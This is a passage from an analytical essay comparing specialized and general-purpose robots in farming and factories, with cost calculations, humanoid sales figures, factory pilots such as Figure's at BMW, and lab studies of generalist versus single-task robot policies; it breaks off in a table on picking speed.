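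Contracting is another way to use a machine for more hours. Roughly a quarter of American farms in 1940 had neither a tractor nor a draft animal, and Olmstead and Rhode think that many of them hired contractors who brought their own. Combine crews still follow the ripening wheat north across the Great Plains. Contracting works less well within a single district, where all the neighbours want the machine in the same fortnight.

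### Milking and weeding

Cows need milking every day, so specialized robots are much easier to sell to dairy farms. Commercial milking robots first appeared in the Netherlands in the early 1990s. A cow walks into a stall, usually for the feed, and an arm cleans her teats and attaches the milking cups. If 60 cows each come two and a half times a day and stay for seven minutes, the stall is in use 17.5 hours a day, all year, which is far more than almost any other farm machine.

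The barn makes the milking robot's task easier, much as the floor does in a robotic warehouse. The cow walks to the stall on her own, the stall holds her roughly in place, and a farmer can favour cows whose udders suit the machine. Nobody approves each milking, but the farmer reads the alerts and deals with the cows the machine couldn't handle.

Weeding has become a promising job for machines with cameras. John Deere's See & Spray uses cameras along a sprayer's boom to find weeds and opens only the nozzles above them. Laser weeders kill weeds with heat instead of chemicals, and an ordinary tractor can pull some of them. The savings from targeted spraying grow with the area a machine covers. For example, if herbicide cost $20 an acre and the cameras halved its use, a farmer with 5,000 acres would save $50,000 a year, while one with 200 acres would save $2,000.

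Mistakes also do less harm in weeding than in harvesting. A weeder that misses one weed in ten has still removed most of the competition for the crop, and it can damage weeds freely as long as it doesn't kill the crop plants. A fruit picker has to handle the fruit the farmer wants to sell without bruising it.

### Picking fruit one at a time

Apples for the fresh market bruise easily, so growers can't shake them off the tree. A robot has to find each fruit among the leaves, grip it and detach it without damaging it or its neighbours. *End-Effector Technologies for Fruit Harvesting Robots* (2026), a review of research from 2010 to 2025, gives the best results for each crop and the kind of gripper that achieved them.

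| Crop | Type of gripper | Success | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Suction and gripping combined | 87% | Under 5% |
| Tomato | Soft or air-driven fingers | 90% | Under 5% |
| Citrus | Flexible fingers | 95% | Under 5% |
| Kiwifruit | Combined gripper | 90% | 10% |
| Strawberry | Soft fingers guided by cameras | 62% | Under 5% |
| Cucumber | Suction cup and cutter | 57% | 4.7% |

The variety of grippers is at least as informative as the percentages, because it reflects a trade-off between handling many crops and handling one efficiently. No single gripper does well at everything. The percentages probably overstate performance, since most come from laboratories or greenhouses, often with the fruit in plain view. The studies also define success and damage differently.

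Data on older robots is also incomplete. Developers had published damage rates for only 13 of 47 fruit-picking systems from the two decades to 2020, and eight of those rates were 10% or higher. Only three of the systems with published picking times could compete with people on speed.

Recent trials on working farms have produced mixed results. The robot in *Development of a Tomato Harvesting Robot* (Kuga, Yokoue and colleagues, 2026) harvested 45% of 159 target tomatoes in a commercial greenhouse. An apple-picking robot did better in two commercial orchards in Washington State during the 2025 harvest. *A Modular Dual-Arm Apple Harvesting Robot with Enhanced Field Performance* (Zhu, Arunachalam and colleagues, 2026) reports that, over 1,738 picking cycles, the robot's arms succeeded in 80.0% of their attempts and took an average of 7.53 seconds for each. Of the apples they picked, 91.2% kept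 the highest US grade.

The machine rides on a trailer behind a tractor, and an operator decides where it stops. Two arms, one above the other, work on the same tree. Each ends in a soft silicone cup that holds the apple by suction and twists it off. The cup still seals if it lands up to 1.5 centimetres off centre, so the cameras only need to find the middle of the fruit, not its exact shape or angle. The software that finds the apples uses foundation models that the team adapted to the orchard. The robot combines this fairly general vision with a hand specialized for picking apples.

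Progress on the success rate seems to have slowed. Earlier robots from the same group managed 52.1% in the field, then between 65% and 82% depending on the orchard. *Advancement and Field Evaluation of a Dual-arm Apple Harvesting Robot* (2025) reports that the previous two-armed version reached 80.7% and 79.7% in two orchards. Orchards differ, so the newest robot may have improved even though its rate is still 80%. The previous version also ran its arms at only 60% of full speed to avoid damaging the trees, which shows that a robot with fast enough motors can still lose time.

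If both arms of the 2025 robot were always busy, they would make about 956 attempts an hour and pick about 765 apples. At the illustrative price of $200,000, the equipment would cost 28 cents per apple with six weeks of work a year, 14 cents with twelve weeks and less than 4 cents with 48. The real costs would be higher because the trailer has to move between trees. A grower can extend the season by planting early and late varieties, but not to 48 weeks.

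Somebody also has to pick the apples that the robot leaves behind. Suppose it leaves a fifth of the crop, and each of those apples takes a person twice as long to pick as usual because they are scattered and hard to reach. The second round then takes 40% of the labour needed to pick the whole orchard by hand, so the robot harvests 80% of the fruit but saves only 60% of the work. The Fordson had a more severe version of this problem with corn.

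A robot that succeeds in 80% of its attempts may pick less than 80% of the fruit on the tree, since it can skip apples that it doesn't expect to reach. According to *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025), a New Zealand project used the stricter measure, aiming to harvest more than 80% of the available kiwifruit, with each robot arm picking one per second. Apples and kiwifruit grow differently, but the apple robot's arms would need to be more than seven times as fast to match that pace.

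Firms that build robots for a single crop have struggled. Abundant Robotics, an American company whose machine sucked apples off the tree through a tube, closed in 2021, saying it had not won enough of a market to keep going through the pandemic. Its product may have been poor, or it may have just been a bad year for raising money, and one failed company is weak evidence either way. But the calculations above suggest why investors might hesitate. A single-crop firm can test its robot properly for only a few weeks a year, and its customers have only those weeks to earn back the price.

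Cheap labour may have slowed the development of fruit-picking robots as much as technical limits did. Until fairly recently, American farms could hire enough immigrant workers that they had little reason to invest in replacing them, according to Choices' *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce*. The robots' slow progress therefore doesn't only reflect how hard the job is. The tomato harvester also appeared to be selling slowly until 1964.

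### One platform, many attachments

Tractors made seasonal work cheaper by using one expensive vehicle for many jobs. If the maker of the $200,000 harvester could split it into a $150,000 vehicle and a $50,000 picking attachment, the vehicle could work 40 weeks a year at various jobs, while the attachment worked for six. With the same required return and the same 60-hour week, the vehicle would cost about $24 per hour of picking and the attachment about $53. The total of $77 is a little over a third of the $211 for the single-purpose machine, even though the attachment is idle for just as much of the year as that machine.

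Nearly all farm jobs need a machine that can cross a field and supply power, so it makes sense to build one tractor and use it for many of them. The jobs differ mostly where the machine meets the plant, and there a blade, spindle or suction cup made for one crop usually works better than a device meant for all crops. The connection between tractor and implement also matters a great deal. Agricultural engineers thought the Ferguson three-point hitch, which Ford introduced on its tractors in 1938, transformed what a tractor could do with the implements it already pulled.

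The laser weeder behind a tractor and the apple robot on its trailer both follow this pattern. They are specialized machines that rely on a general-purpose vehicle to move them, and usually on its driver too. If the vehicle also carried the cameras and software, the attachments could get even cheaper, because each would no longer need its own.

The self-propelled combine illustrates the limits of sharing one vehicle between jobs. A two-horse team could often plough an acre for less than a small tractor, but it might not finish the field before the season ended, and Olmstead and Rhode think such deadlines often mattered more than the cost per acre. A shared vehicle can also miss a deadline when two jobs fall due in the same week, so the farmer has to buy a second one or let one of the crops wait.

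## General-purpose robots at work today: counts and field trials

A tractor can do many jobs because farmers attach different implements to it. Makers of humanoid robots instead want a machine that can take over a person's job using the tools and shelves already there. Firms have now bought enough of these robots for some sales figures to exist, and a few factories have put them to work.

### How many are in use

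The International Federation of Robotics, a trade association whose members include robot makers, has compiled statistics for three decades and recently began counting humanoids too. Its figures for 2025 are:

| Kind of robot | Number |
|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million |
| Industrial robots installed during the year | Over 600,000 |
| Professional transport and logistics robots sold | 117,500 |
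| Full-size humanoids sold | About 7,000 |

Factories installed more than 85 industrial robots for each humanoid sold. The industrial figures come from the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, published on 24 September 2026. The other figures come from a release six days later, which appears in LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026).

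The International Federation of Robotics judges that most uses of humanoids "remain specialized and often require human teleoperation", or remote control by a person. It also sees no strong business case for humanoids yet, particularly in industry. In May 2026 it predicted that industrial robots would remain central to manufacturing and that factories would not adopt humanoids as universal helpers in the near or medium term. The federation's members include makers of industrial robots, so it is not a neutral forecaster.

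A teleoperated robot that can do many jobs gets much of its range from the person at the controls, which complicates any claim that the robot itself is general-purpose. It may still be worth buying, for instance to keep people out of a dangerous area, but it saves little labour unless one operator can look after several robots.

### What the counts can't show

New products sell in small numbers at first, whether or not they later succeed. Few American farms had a tractor in 1920, yet tractors went on to succeed. Humanoid sales are also growing fast. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the research firm IDC counted about 18,500 shipments in 2025 and close to 25,000 in the first half of 2026.

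IDC's total for 2025 is more than two and a half times the federation's, probably because they count different things. The federation's figure covers only robots taller than 140 centimetres and excludes consumer and military models, according to Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). The federation's service-robot data come from a sample of 238 suppliers and include no estimate of other suppliers' sales. The transport figure counts sales, so it may well omit the robots that Amazon builds for itself.

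Many of the humanoids aren't doing productive work. The federation's secretary general, Susanne Bieller, told Reuters that many had gone to research institutions and to companies that use them to generate training data for AI models. IDC estimates that about 70% of shipments in the first half of 2026 went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and government data-collection centres. The share that went into real-world work rose from about 16% in 2025 to around 30%. Applied to IDC's totals, those shares give roughly 3,000 working humanoids shipped in all of 2025 and 7,500 in the following six months. The number at work is therefore much smaller than the number sold, but it is growing even faster.

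The comparison with industrial robots is also weaker evidence for specialization than it looks. Industrial robots are fairly general machines themselves, and in car body shops they displaced many dedicated welding machines. The federation's figures leave out transfer machines, bottle cappers and other fixed equipment. A high ratio of robot arms to humanoids suggests that buyers prefer the arms, but it doesn't show how either compares with a dedicated machine.

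The meaning of "humanoid" may change too. The federation requires a human-like appearance and autonomous operation in surroundings designed for people, but not legs. Brooks predicts that companies will keep using the word for robots with wheels, simple grippers or three arms, built for different specialized jobs. If he is right, specialized robots could account for part of a future boom in humanoid sales.

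Bank of America expects 1.2 million humanoid robots to ship in 2030, while IDC expects more than 750,000. The consultancy Gartner predicts that fewer than 20 companies will have put humanoids into production use in manufacturing or supply chains by 2028. These forecasts could all be roughly right if a few very large companies buy most of the robots.

### Figure's robots at BMW

The best-documented factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure AI, a Californian company, supplied two of its Figure 02 humanoids for an 11-month pilot that ended in 2025, according to Assembly Magazine. In the body shop, a robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a fixture, each within 5 millimetres of the correct position. A conventional robot arm then welded them.

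Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the targets set for the robots. They were to complete a cycle in 84 seconds, including 37 seconds to load the parts, place all three parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and finish each shift without anyone having to pause or reset them. It does not report how often the robots met these targets.

It does report that the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts in more than 1,250 hours. At three parts per cycle, that is about 24 cycles an hour, or 150 seconds per cycle. The robots may have worked continuously and missed the 84-second target by about 66 seconds per cycle. But they contributed to about 30,000 cars, roughly one per cycle, so they may instead have spent a lot of time waiting for the line. If they met the target, they were idle for about 44% of their running time.

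The forearm failed more often than any other part of the robot. Figure had to fit three directions of movement, the electronics and cooling into a small space. It redesigned the wrist electronics for its next model, Figure 03, and retired the Figure 02 robots.

In June 2026, BMW began testing Figure 03 on a different job, described in Torka's *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The robot takes unsorted components from large containers and puts them into a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. An automated vehicle then takes the trolley away. In August, Ulrich Wieland, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, said of the robots that "they're still slower than humans" and that development was moving quickly, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. Neither he nor BMW's announcement reported an error rate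 or how often people had to help.

Figure 03 can work for four to five hours before it has to charge, and a second robot can then take its place, according to Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*. The Miami Herald puts the price of a humanoid in a Western factory pilot at $90,000 to $100,000. Suppose a station needs two robots at $95,000 each, and they have to return 38% of their price each year, as in Whitney's assembly model. Before repairs and supervision, the pair would cost about $29 an hour if the station ran ten hours a day, 250 days a year, or about $14 an hour if it ran 20 hours a day.

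Figure has claimed that its newer robots work at BMW for about $25 an hour, which is plausible given those numbers. But if a robot works at 60% of a person's speed, its work costs as much as the same work done by a person paid about $42 an hour. Without knowing the robots' actual speed, we can't tell whether BMW is saving money.

The two trials also didn't test the main selling point of a humanoid, that the same robot can move from one job to another. Figure 02 did a single job for 11 months, which an ordinary industrial robot can also do, and a new model took over for the next job, sorting parts. Figure 02 might have been able to learn that job too, but Figure and BMW never showed the same robot doing both.

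### Other car makers

Mercedes is testing humanoids from Apptronik, an American company, for sorting and handling components. Hyundai intends to use robots from Boston Dynamics, which it owns, to organize parts for assembly workers. Carscoops reports no speeds, error rates or amounts of human help for either project, so they are evidence of the carmakers' interest but not of the robots' performance. Hyundai also has a product to promote, so its plans are weaker evidence than an outside customer's would be.

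BMW, Mercedes and Hyundai have all chosen to use humanoids for handling parts before assembly, a job close to what the earliest industrial robots did. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) describes a slightly different job in Germany, where a humanoid called AEON helps assemble battery modules. Bieller said car makers' pilots usually involve fewer than ten robots per plant, but sometimes a few dozen.

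Tesla began building its Optimus humanoid on a production line in California in the last quarter of 2026. Elon Musk told investors on 21 October that output would grow slowly at first and that Tesla would need at least a year to reach 20,000 robots a week. At that rate, Tesla would take about 30 weeks to build as many robots as factories worldwide installed in 2025. Other companies will not be able to buy one until about the end of 2027, and Musk expects the first sales to be for factory work and for jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or continuous.

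These are production plans, with no figures for how quickly or reliably Optimus does a factory job. BNN Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s robot army would be his most ambitious plan yet* (2026) describes Musk as betting Tesla's future on humanoids instead of cars. Tesla is therefore likely to use Optimus in its own factories, but with so much at stake, it may keep doing so for a while even if something else would be cheaper.

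### Garment and electronics factories in China

Chinese companies have published more figures. Those below are the companies' own, as reported in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) and the 潮新闻 news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (2026).

| Robot and job | Speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Aitu's garment robot, separating and placing fabric | 20 to 30% of a worker's efficiency | 97% of separations |
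| G2, in an electronics factory | 2,283 tasks in eight hours | No errors |
| G2, tapping holes in seat-belt parts | As little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker | No figure |
| Robotera's M7, turning and sorting parcels | Over 85% of a worker's efficiency | No figure |

Aitu's 97% figure applies to one type of product and one fabric. The robot loads cut pieces into sewing machines, and it needs different hands for different steps. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that such robots still can't run a whole production process without people. At a trade show in May 2026, a reporter watched the robot take ten seconds just to bring a piece of fabric to the table.

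In July Aitu estimated that the robot could pay for itself in about 18 months at its current efficiency. This is hard to reconcile with the 20 to 30% efficiency that its chief executive had given a month earlier. Suppose a garment worker costs $12,000 a year. A robot that works a quarter as fast does $3,000 worth of work a year on one shift, or $9,000 on three. To pay for itself in 18 months, it could cost no more than $4,500 or $13,500, even if nobody had to look after it. The average humanoid shipped in early 2026 cost about $29,600, according to a Forbes calculation that Sellers cites. Aitu's estimate therefore looks optimistic, unless its robot is unusually cheap or became much faster between June and July.

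The G2, from PIABOT Robotics, did better. On the seat-belt line, it reduced the time for tapping (cutting a screw thread inside a hole) from 18 seconds to as little as 12.9. That is 28% less time per part, which allows 40% more parts per hour, though Xinhua calls it an improvement of roughly one-third. The average gain was presumably smaller, since 12.9 seconds was the robot's best time.

Comparing the G2 only with a worker is also too lenient a test. Tapping the same holes in the same aluminium parts is a standard job for a dedicated machine, so the G2 would have to beat that machine on cost too. It might, if the factory makes too few of each part to justify a dedicated machine.

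The 2,283 tasks without an error all come from a single eight-hour trial. If that trial was typical and errors occur independently, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 0.13%, or one in 760. But a company is more likely to publicize a perfect day than an ordinary one, so the true rate could easily be higher.

Robotera's robot turns parcels so that their labels face up, then puts them in the right slot, at a peak rate of 1,200 an hour. This is one of the better results for a robot with human-like hands. But half of the job, turning the parcels, would be unnecessary if the owner were willing to change the line and install a scanner that reads labels on every side.

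The 潮新闻 reporter asked several manufacturers to show their humanoids at work, and they all declined. They usually explained that the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment. At one of the car maker Zeekr's factories, the whole group had gone back. This is a sensible way to develop a product, but it means the published figures probably describe the robots when they were working well.

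Chinese sales are also an imperfect test of competitiveness because the state is encouraging them. Xinhua describes a national programme to build the capacity to deploy humanoids on a scale of 10,000 by the end of 2026, and several provinces offer money or orders. Labour shortages also create real demand. Lou said that garment factories can't recruit or keep enough workers, a problem Toyota also had around 1990.

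### One body for many jobs

Humanoid makers argue that their robots spare customers the cost of redesigning a site. Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, said that a humanoid suits factories designed for people and copes better with unstructured surroundings, though he sees it as a complement to ordinary industrial robots. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* (2026) goes further and concludes that neither fixed automation nor an ordinary robot arm could do the job of sorting parts for the assembly line. The containers and parts shift in transit, so a robot can't repeat one fixed series of movements, and it also has to step around and pull a heavy cart.

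Shifting parts are a good reason to give the robot cameras and software that can correct its movements, but Amazon's arms already have both. The need to move around is a better argument against an arm bolted to the floor, but a robot can move on wheels instead of legs, as Aitu's own does. General Motors is experimenting with robots that have arms and hands but don't walk. Its product chief, Sterling Anderson, has said that hands are useful in factories but that "it's not clear that legs are".

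The makers' other argument is about mass production. Figure's chief executive has contrasted millions of different robots, each for its own task, with one humanoid that can do millions of tasks. If a robot costs $50 million to design, the design adds $100,000 to the price of each robot when the company sells 500, but only $500 when it sells 100,000. Drexler similarly argued that software developers could spread the cost of training over many copies. With robots, spreading the cost favours the general machine, because more customers can use the same design.

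Figure says it can now build 12,000 robots a year and expects to reach 100,000 within four years. Bank of America projects that a humanoid could cost less than $17,000 by 2030. At the wage in Whitney's example, that price would justify buying a robot even if it took twice as long as a person and worked only one shift. Cheaper motors, cameras and AI would also reduce the price of specialized robots, but makers of low-volume machines would still have to recover their design costs from fewer customers.

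Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, thinks factories often have simpler options than humanoids. The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026) quotes him as calling them "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" for basic tasks such as sorting parts. His prices aren't literal, and somebody still has to design and install a cheap device. He also found that productivity rose most at firms that combined automation with worker training.

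How far he is right depends on how many jobs the robot does. Suppose a humanoid costs $95,000 plus $10,000 to teach it each job, while a simple device costs $30,000 per job, including installation. If the jobs don't overlap, the humanoid becomes cheaper with the fifth job. If its price falls to $17,000, it is cheaper from the first. But if the simple device costs $5,000 per job, the humanoid never becomes cheaper, because teaching it a job costs more than buying the device. In the long run, the cost of teaching may matter more than the price of the robot.

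### Touch and dexterity

These calculations assume the robot can do all the jobs. Brooks thinks today's humanoids won't be able to, because their makers are training them on the wrong data. Figure and Tesla have relied heavily on videos of people using their hands, hoping that a learning system will work out the rest, as such systems did with speech, images and text.

Brooks argues that those earlier successes depended on decades of engineering work on how to capture, store and transmit sound and pictures in forms that preserve what people need to understand them. Speech systems, for instance, usually learn from a version of the sound that separates the frequencies in short slices, rather than from the raw output of a microphone. There is no comparable technology for touch, and a video of a hand doesn't record what the hand feels.

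People rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish researcher Roland Johansson in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic had numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long.

She did light the match, however, and she had spent her life relying on touch to use her hands. A robot that learned without touch might develop other methods. One reader of the essay pointed out that sceptics had once thought machines couldn't master language from text alone, because words refer to things the machines had never experienced. The same reader noted that there is no internet-sized collection of data on dexterity. Another reader suggested that slow robots could still be useful if they worked around the clock.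 Brooks replied that his argument wasn't about speed, and that current methods would not let robots learn the tasks at all.

*Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they hadn't seen before, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Figure counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, such as making a bed or folding towels. These are the company's own results, published in September 2026, but the difference is large enough to suggest that data on human behaviour can help robots a great deal in unfamiliar places.

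It doesn't refute Brooks, because the tasks needed little fine touch. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had singled out towel folding as a task a robot can do by sight, with simple grips and a precision of one to three centimetres. Threading a nut onto a bolt would be a better test. Tan Dapeng, an engineering professor in Zhejiang, told 潮新闻 that humanoids still struggle with screws, partly because the job requires adjusting the angle when a nut is slightly out of standard, as an experienced mechanic does. Volkswagen's machines in Hall 54 also had trouble with bad threads.

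Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and cameras in its palms, so Brooks's description of a purely visual approach is somewhat out of date. His forecast is easier to test than his explanation. He wrote, apparently in late 2025, that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. That forecast would be wrong if garment factories that bought Aitu's robots with their own money recovered the price in about 18 months.

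### A trial that would settle more

In a better trial, a manufacturer with no stake in the robot maker would pay full price for ten humanoids and move them between five jobs over two years, without altering the site. The manufacturer would choose the jobs, including some that need a good sense of touch. For each job, an independent observer would record the number of good parts, the hours spent teaching the robots, and all human help, including remote steering. The manufacturer would also get firm prices for doing the same jobs with conventional automation and with people. This need not be unusually expensive, since Agility already charges employers about $500,000 to test its Digit robot.

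If the humanoids made good parts more cheaply than both the workers and the conventional equipment, that would be strong evidence against the claim that specialized machines win on cost, at least for jobs that change often. If they were cheaper than only the workers, the effect on the claim would depend on whether the manufacturer could really have bought and installed the conventional equipment in time. If the manufacturer found it cheaper to leave each robot at one station with one kind of hand, the robots would in effect be expensive specialized machines.

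## Controlled experiments: generalist and single-task robot policies

A factory trial of a humanoid tests the robot's body, its software and the choice of job at once. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the robot and task the same and change only the software's training data. They can then measure whether training on many tasks helps or hurts performance on one of them.

The robots in these experiments run a policy, which is software that has learned to turn camera images, the position of the arms and usually a written instruction into movements. To train it, a person steers the robot through a task, often hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to produce similar movements when it receives similar images, so engineers don't have to write them out.

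A single-task policy learns from demonstrations of one task. A generalist policy learns from demonstrations of many, and its developers may then fine-tune it on the task they care about. A good result for a generalist can mean quite different things:

- Broad training helps. After fine-tuning, the generalist does a task better than a policy that trained only on that task.
- Fine-tuning is unnecessary. The generalist does the task as well as a specialist without any extra training.
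- Learned policies can replace conventional automation. The policy does the task as well as a machine that engineers programmed in the usual way.

### Toyota's blind trials

The most careful comparison is *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, by Toyota Research Institute's LBM Team (2025). The team trained a generalist on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, roughly a third of which were the institute's own and covered 532 tasks. They compared this generalist with versions of it fine-tuned on one task each and with single-task policies trained from scratch, all using the same network design.

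The real-world tests used two robot arms at a table. Three tasks were short and came from the generalist's training, such as putting a kiwi fruit in the centre of the table. Five were new and much longer, such as coring and slicing an apple. Each policy made 50 attempts at a task under each set of conditions. The person running the test did not know which policy was in control, the order was random, and every policy faced the same starting arrangements. The team also ran over 47,000 attempts in simulation.

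Some tests used "shifted" conditions, which differed from those in the task's training data. On the real robots, this meant a different workstation, or unfamiliar objects and clutter. In simulation, it meant changes to the lighting, colours and camera positions. For tasks that the generalist had already seen in training, the comparisons with single-task policies came out as follows:

| Generalist and test | Clearly better | No clear difference | Clearly worse |
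|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, real robots, all conditions | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned, simulation, normal conditions | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned, simulation, shifted conditions | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Not fine-tuned, real robots, all conditions | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Not fine-tuned, simulation, normal conditions | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Not fine-tuned, simulation, shifted conditions | 4 | 10 | 2 |

Broad training helped, mostly when conditions changed, but the advantage was dependable only after fine-tuning. Where there was "no clear difference" between two policies, the trials could easily have missed a modest one, because with 50 attempts and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

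Fine-tuning could also go wrong. In one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, the fine-tuned policy succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of its 200 attempts, the robot never moved away from its starting position.

On the five new real-world tasks, the fine-tuned generalist had a clearly higher success rate than the single-task policy in two and got clearly further through the steps in four. It sometimes finished setting a breakfast table, which the single-task policy never did, and it outperformed that policy even when trained on only 15% of the demonstrations. The Toyota team estimates that a fine-tuned generalist needs three to five times less data to match a policy trained from scratch.

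The comparison was fair to the single-task policies, which trained for 100,000 steps on real tasks, while fine-tuning the generalist took 30,000. Because of a coding error, the generalist learned from some wrongly scaled data, which probably made its results slightly worse. More seriously, the team did not measure how much the results would change if it trained the same policies again.

Needing less data makes a changeover cheaper. Suppose a single-task policy requires ten hours of demonstrations. If fine-tuning the generalist takes three to five times less data, it saves 6.7 to 8 hours per task, so the savings match the 1,700 hours used to train the generalist after roughly 210 to 255 tasks. Few factories have that many tasks to automate, but a company that supplies policies to hundreds of factories might.

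This result is fairly close to what Drexler expected. The broad ability is in the development process, and the customer gets a policy for one job. The result is much less favorable to developers who hope to build only narrow systems, because the best narrow policies in this study started as a broad one.

### Pooling data from many robots

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023), an earlier collaboration that included Google DeepMind, tested whether a robot can also learn from data collected on other kinds of robot. The researchers pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot, trained policies on data from nine of those kinds, and ran 3,600 trials on six robots. Each narrow policy in this study learned from a single dataset, which could still include many tasks.

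Where the original dataset was small, pooling helped a lot. A fairly small model called RT-1-X beat the policy built by the dataset's creators in four cases out of five, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where the original dataset was large, the results were less encouraging:

| Robot and test site | RT-1, one dataset | RT-1-X, pooled data | RT-2-X, pooled data and a much larger model |
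|---|---|---|---|
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |

RT-1 and RT-1-X have the same design, so the small model got worse at each robot's work when it was trained on data from all of them. O'Neill and colleagues concluded that the larger model outperformed RT-1, but it was ahead in only one of the three tests. It also had over 1,500 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and had been trained on images and text from the web, so its lead can't be attributed entirely to the pooled robot data.

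In a cleaner test, they compared two copies of the large model that differed only in their robot data. On skills missing from the Google robot's own data, the copy trained only on that data succeeded 27.3% of the time, while the copy trained on the pooled data succeeded 75.8% of the time. As in the Toyota study, broad training helped most where the narrow data was lacking.

### Practice on one task

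A policy that only copies people tends to copy their hesitations too. Physical Intelligence, an American company that builds general-purpose robot policies, says it isn't hard to make a robot succeed half of the time but very hard to make it succeed every time. Its remedy is practice, which Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe in these steps:

- Fine-tune the generalist on demonstrations of one task.
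- Let the robot attempt the task many times, with people recording whether it succeeded and sometimes taking over to correct it.
- Train a second network to predict how far each moment is from success, which makes it possible to score the robot's actions.
- Train the policy on all the attempts, with labels that separate the good actions from the bad ones, and then ask it for good ones.

Practice more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone. It also roughly halved failures. Success rates reached at least 90% on every task except folding varied laundry.

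Amin and colleagues had the robot practice assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts by the robot alone and 360 in which a person could step in. If each attempt took five minutes, that would be 160 hours of robot time for one task, some of it with an expert watching. A firm that changes products often would have to repeat something like this for each new task, unless the task were similar enough to need less practice.

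The robot also made espresso for 13 hours straight, though not necessarily without mistakes. If it started a drink every 200 seconds, the time limit in the tests, it would make 234 attempts. At a 90% success rate, about 23 of them would fail.

These experiments compare stages in the training of one model, and none of the policies learned its task from scratch. They show that specializing a generalist is worthwhile, but they don't measure how much the earlier broad training contributed.

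### Generalists without fine-tuning

In early 2026, generalists still tended to do worse than specialists unless developers fine-tuned them. *DM0* (2026) reports that on RoboChallenge, a benchmark that uses physical robots, the specialist version of the DM0 model succeeded 62% of the time and the generalist version 37.3%. The two figures may not cover exactly the same tasks, but the gap is large.

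*Colosseum V2* (2026) compares Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a large generalist model that developers can adapt to new tasks, with ACT, a much smaller model that usually learns its tasks from scratch. In undisturbed two-armed tasks, ACT succeeded 44.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for π0.5, though π0.5 coped better with changes to the scene. The two models were trained with different settings, and π0.5 may have needed more data, so the comparison does not prove that generality caused its lower success rate.

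Physical Intelligence reported a much better result in April 2026. According to *π0.7* (2026), one generalist policy matched the company's separately trained specialists at espresso, laundry and box assembly without any fine-tuning. It got more done per hour than the specialists at box assembly and varied laundry.

However, the generalist had learned partly from recordings of those specialists at work. When the company left out the recordings of its earlier policies, the model performed worse on all of these tasks. The experiment therefore mainly shows that one model can absorb the skills of specialists that have already been trained. The result still bears on Drexler's view that merging unrelated work into one system would gain almost nothing, because the merged system was at least as good as the separate ones and slightly better at some jobs.

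The same model could also do tasks for which no specialist existed. It folded shirts with a large pair of arms, although its training data included no laundry done with those arms, and succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced operators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. For longer unfamiliar tasks, such as toasting a bagel, a person had to talk the robot through the steps. The company could then train a second policy on those instructions, and the robot did the task alone about as well as it had with a person's help.

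Physical Intelligence ran these tests on its own products. In October 2026 it opened a service that lets customers upload data and fine-tune its latest models, so it evidently expects many customers to want a more specialized policy.

*On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (November 2026) tested a more general approach, in which a general AI model commanded the robot directly, with no demonstrations and no training on the tasks. It succeeded in 104 of 108 real-world trials across twelve tasks and three robots. If the trials were independent and typical, its true success rate is probably between 91% and 99%. Two strong policies trained specifically on robot data failed 15 to 20 times as often.

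The paper calls those robot-trained policies "specialists", but they are generalists by the standards of the Toyota study, because each can do many tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the AI model would beat a policy trained for one job, but it does suggest that the older results may soon be out of date. *RoboLab* (2026) reported in April that π0.5 completed 13.5% of the complex tasks in a simulated benchmark, and that policies did worse when instructions were vague or tasks were long. By November the general AI model completed 85.6% of the benchmark's 120 tasks. A model that reasons between movements could be slow, though, and success rates don't measure speed.

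### Speed in a blind test

Buyers care about speed as well as success, and *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measured both for four models that other organizations had built. Each model learned from the same 13 hours of demonstrations, then moved wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another. The operator didn't know which model was running. For comparison, people did the same work by steering the same robot.

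| Controller | Average time per item | Speed relative to a person steering (95% interval) | Runs that ended in a safety stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person steering the robot | 10.5 seconds | 100% | – |
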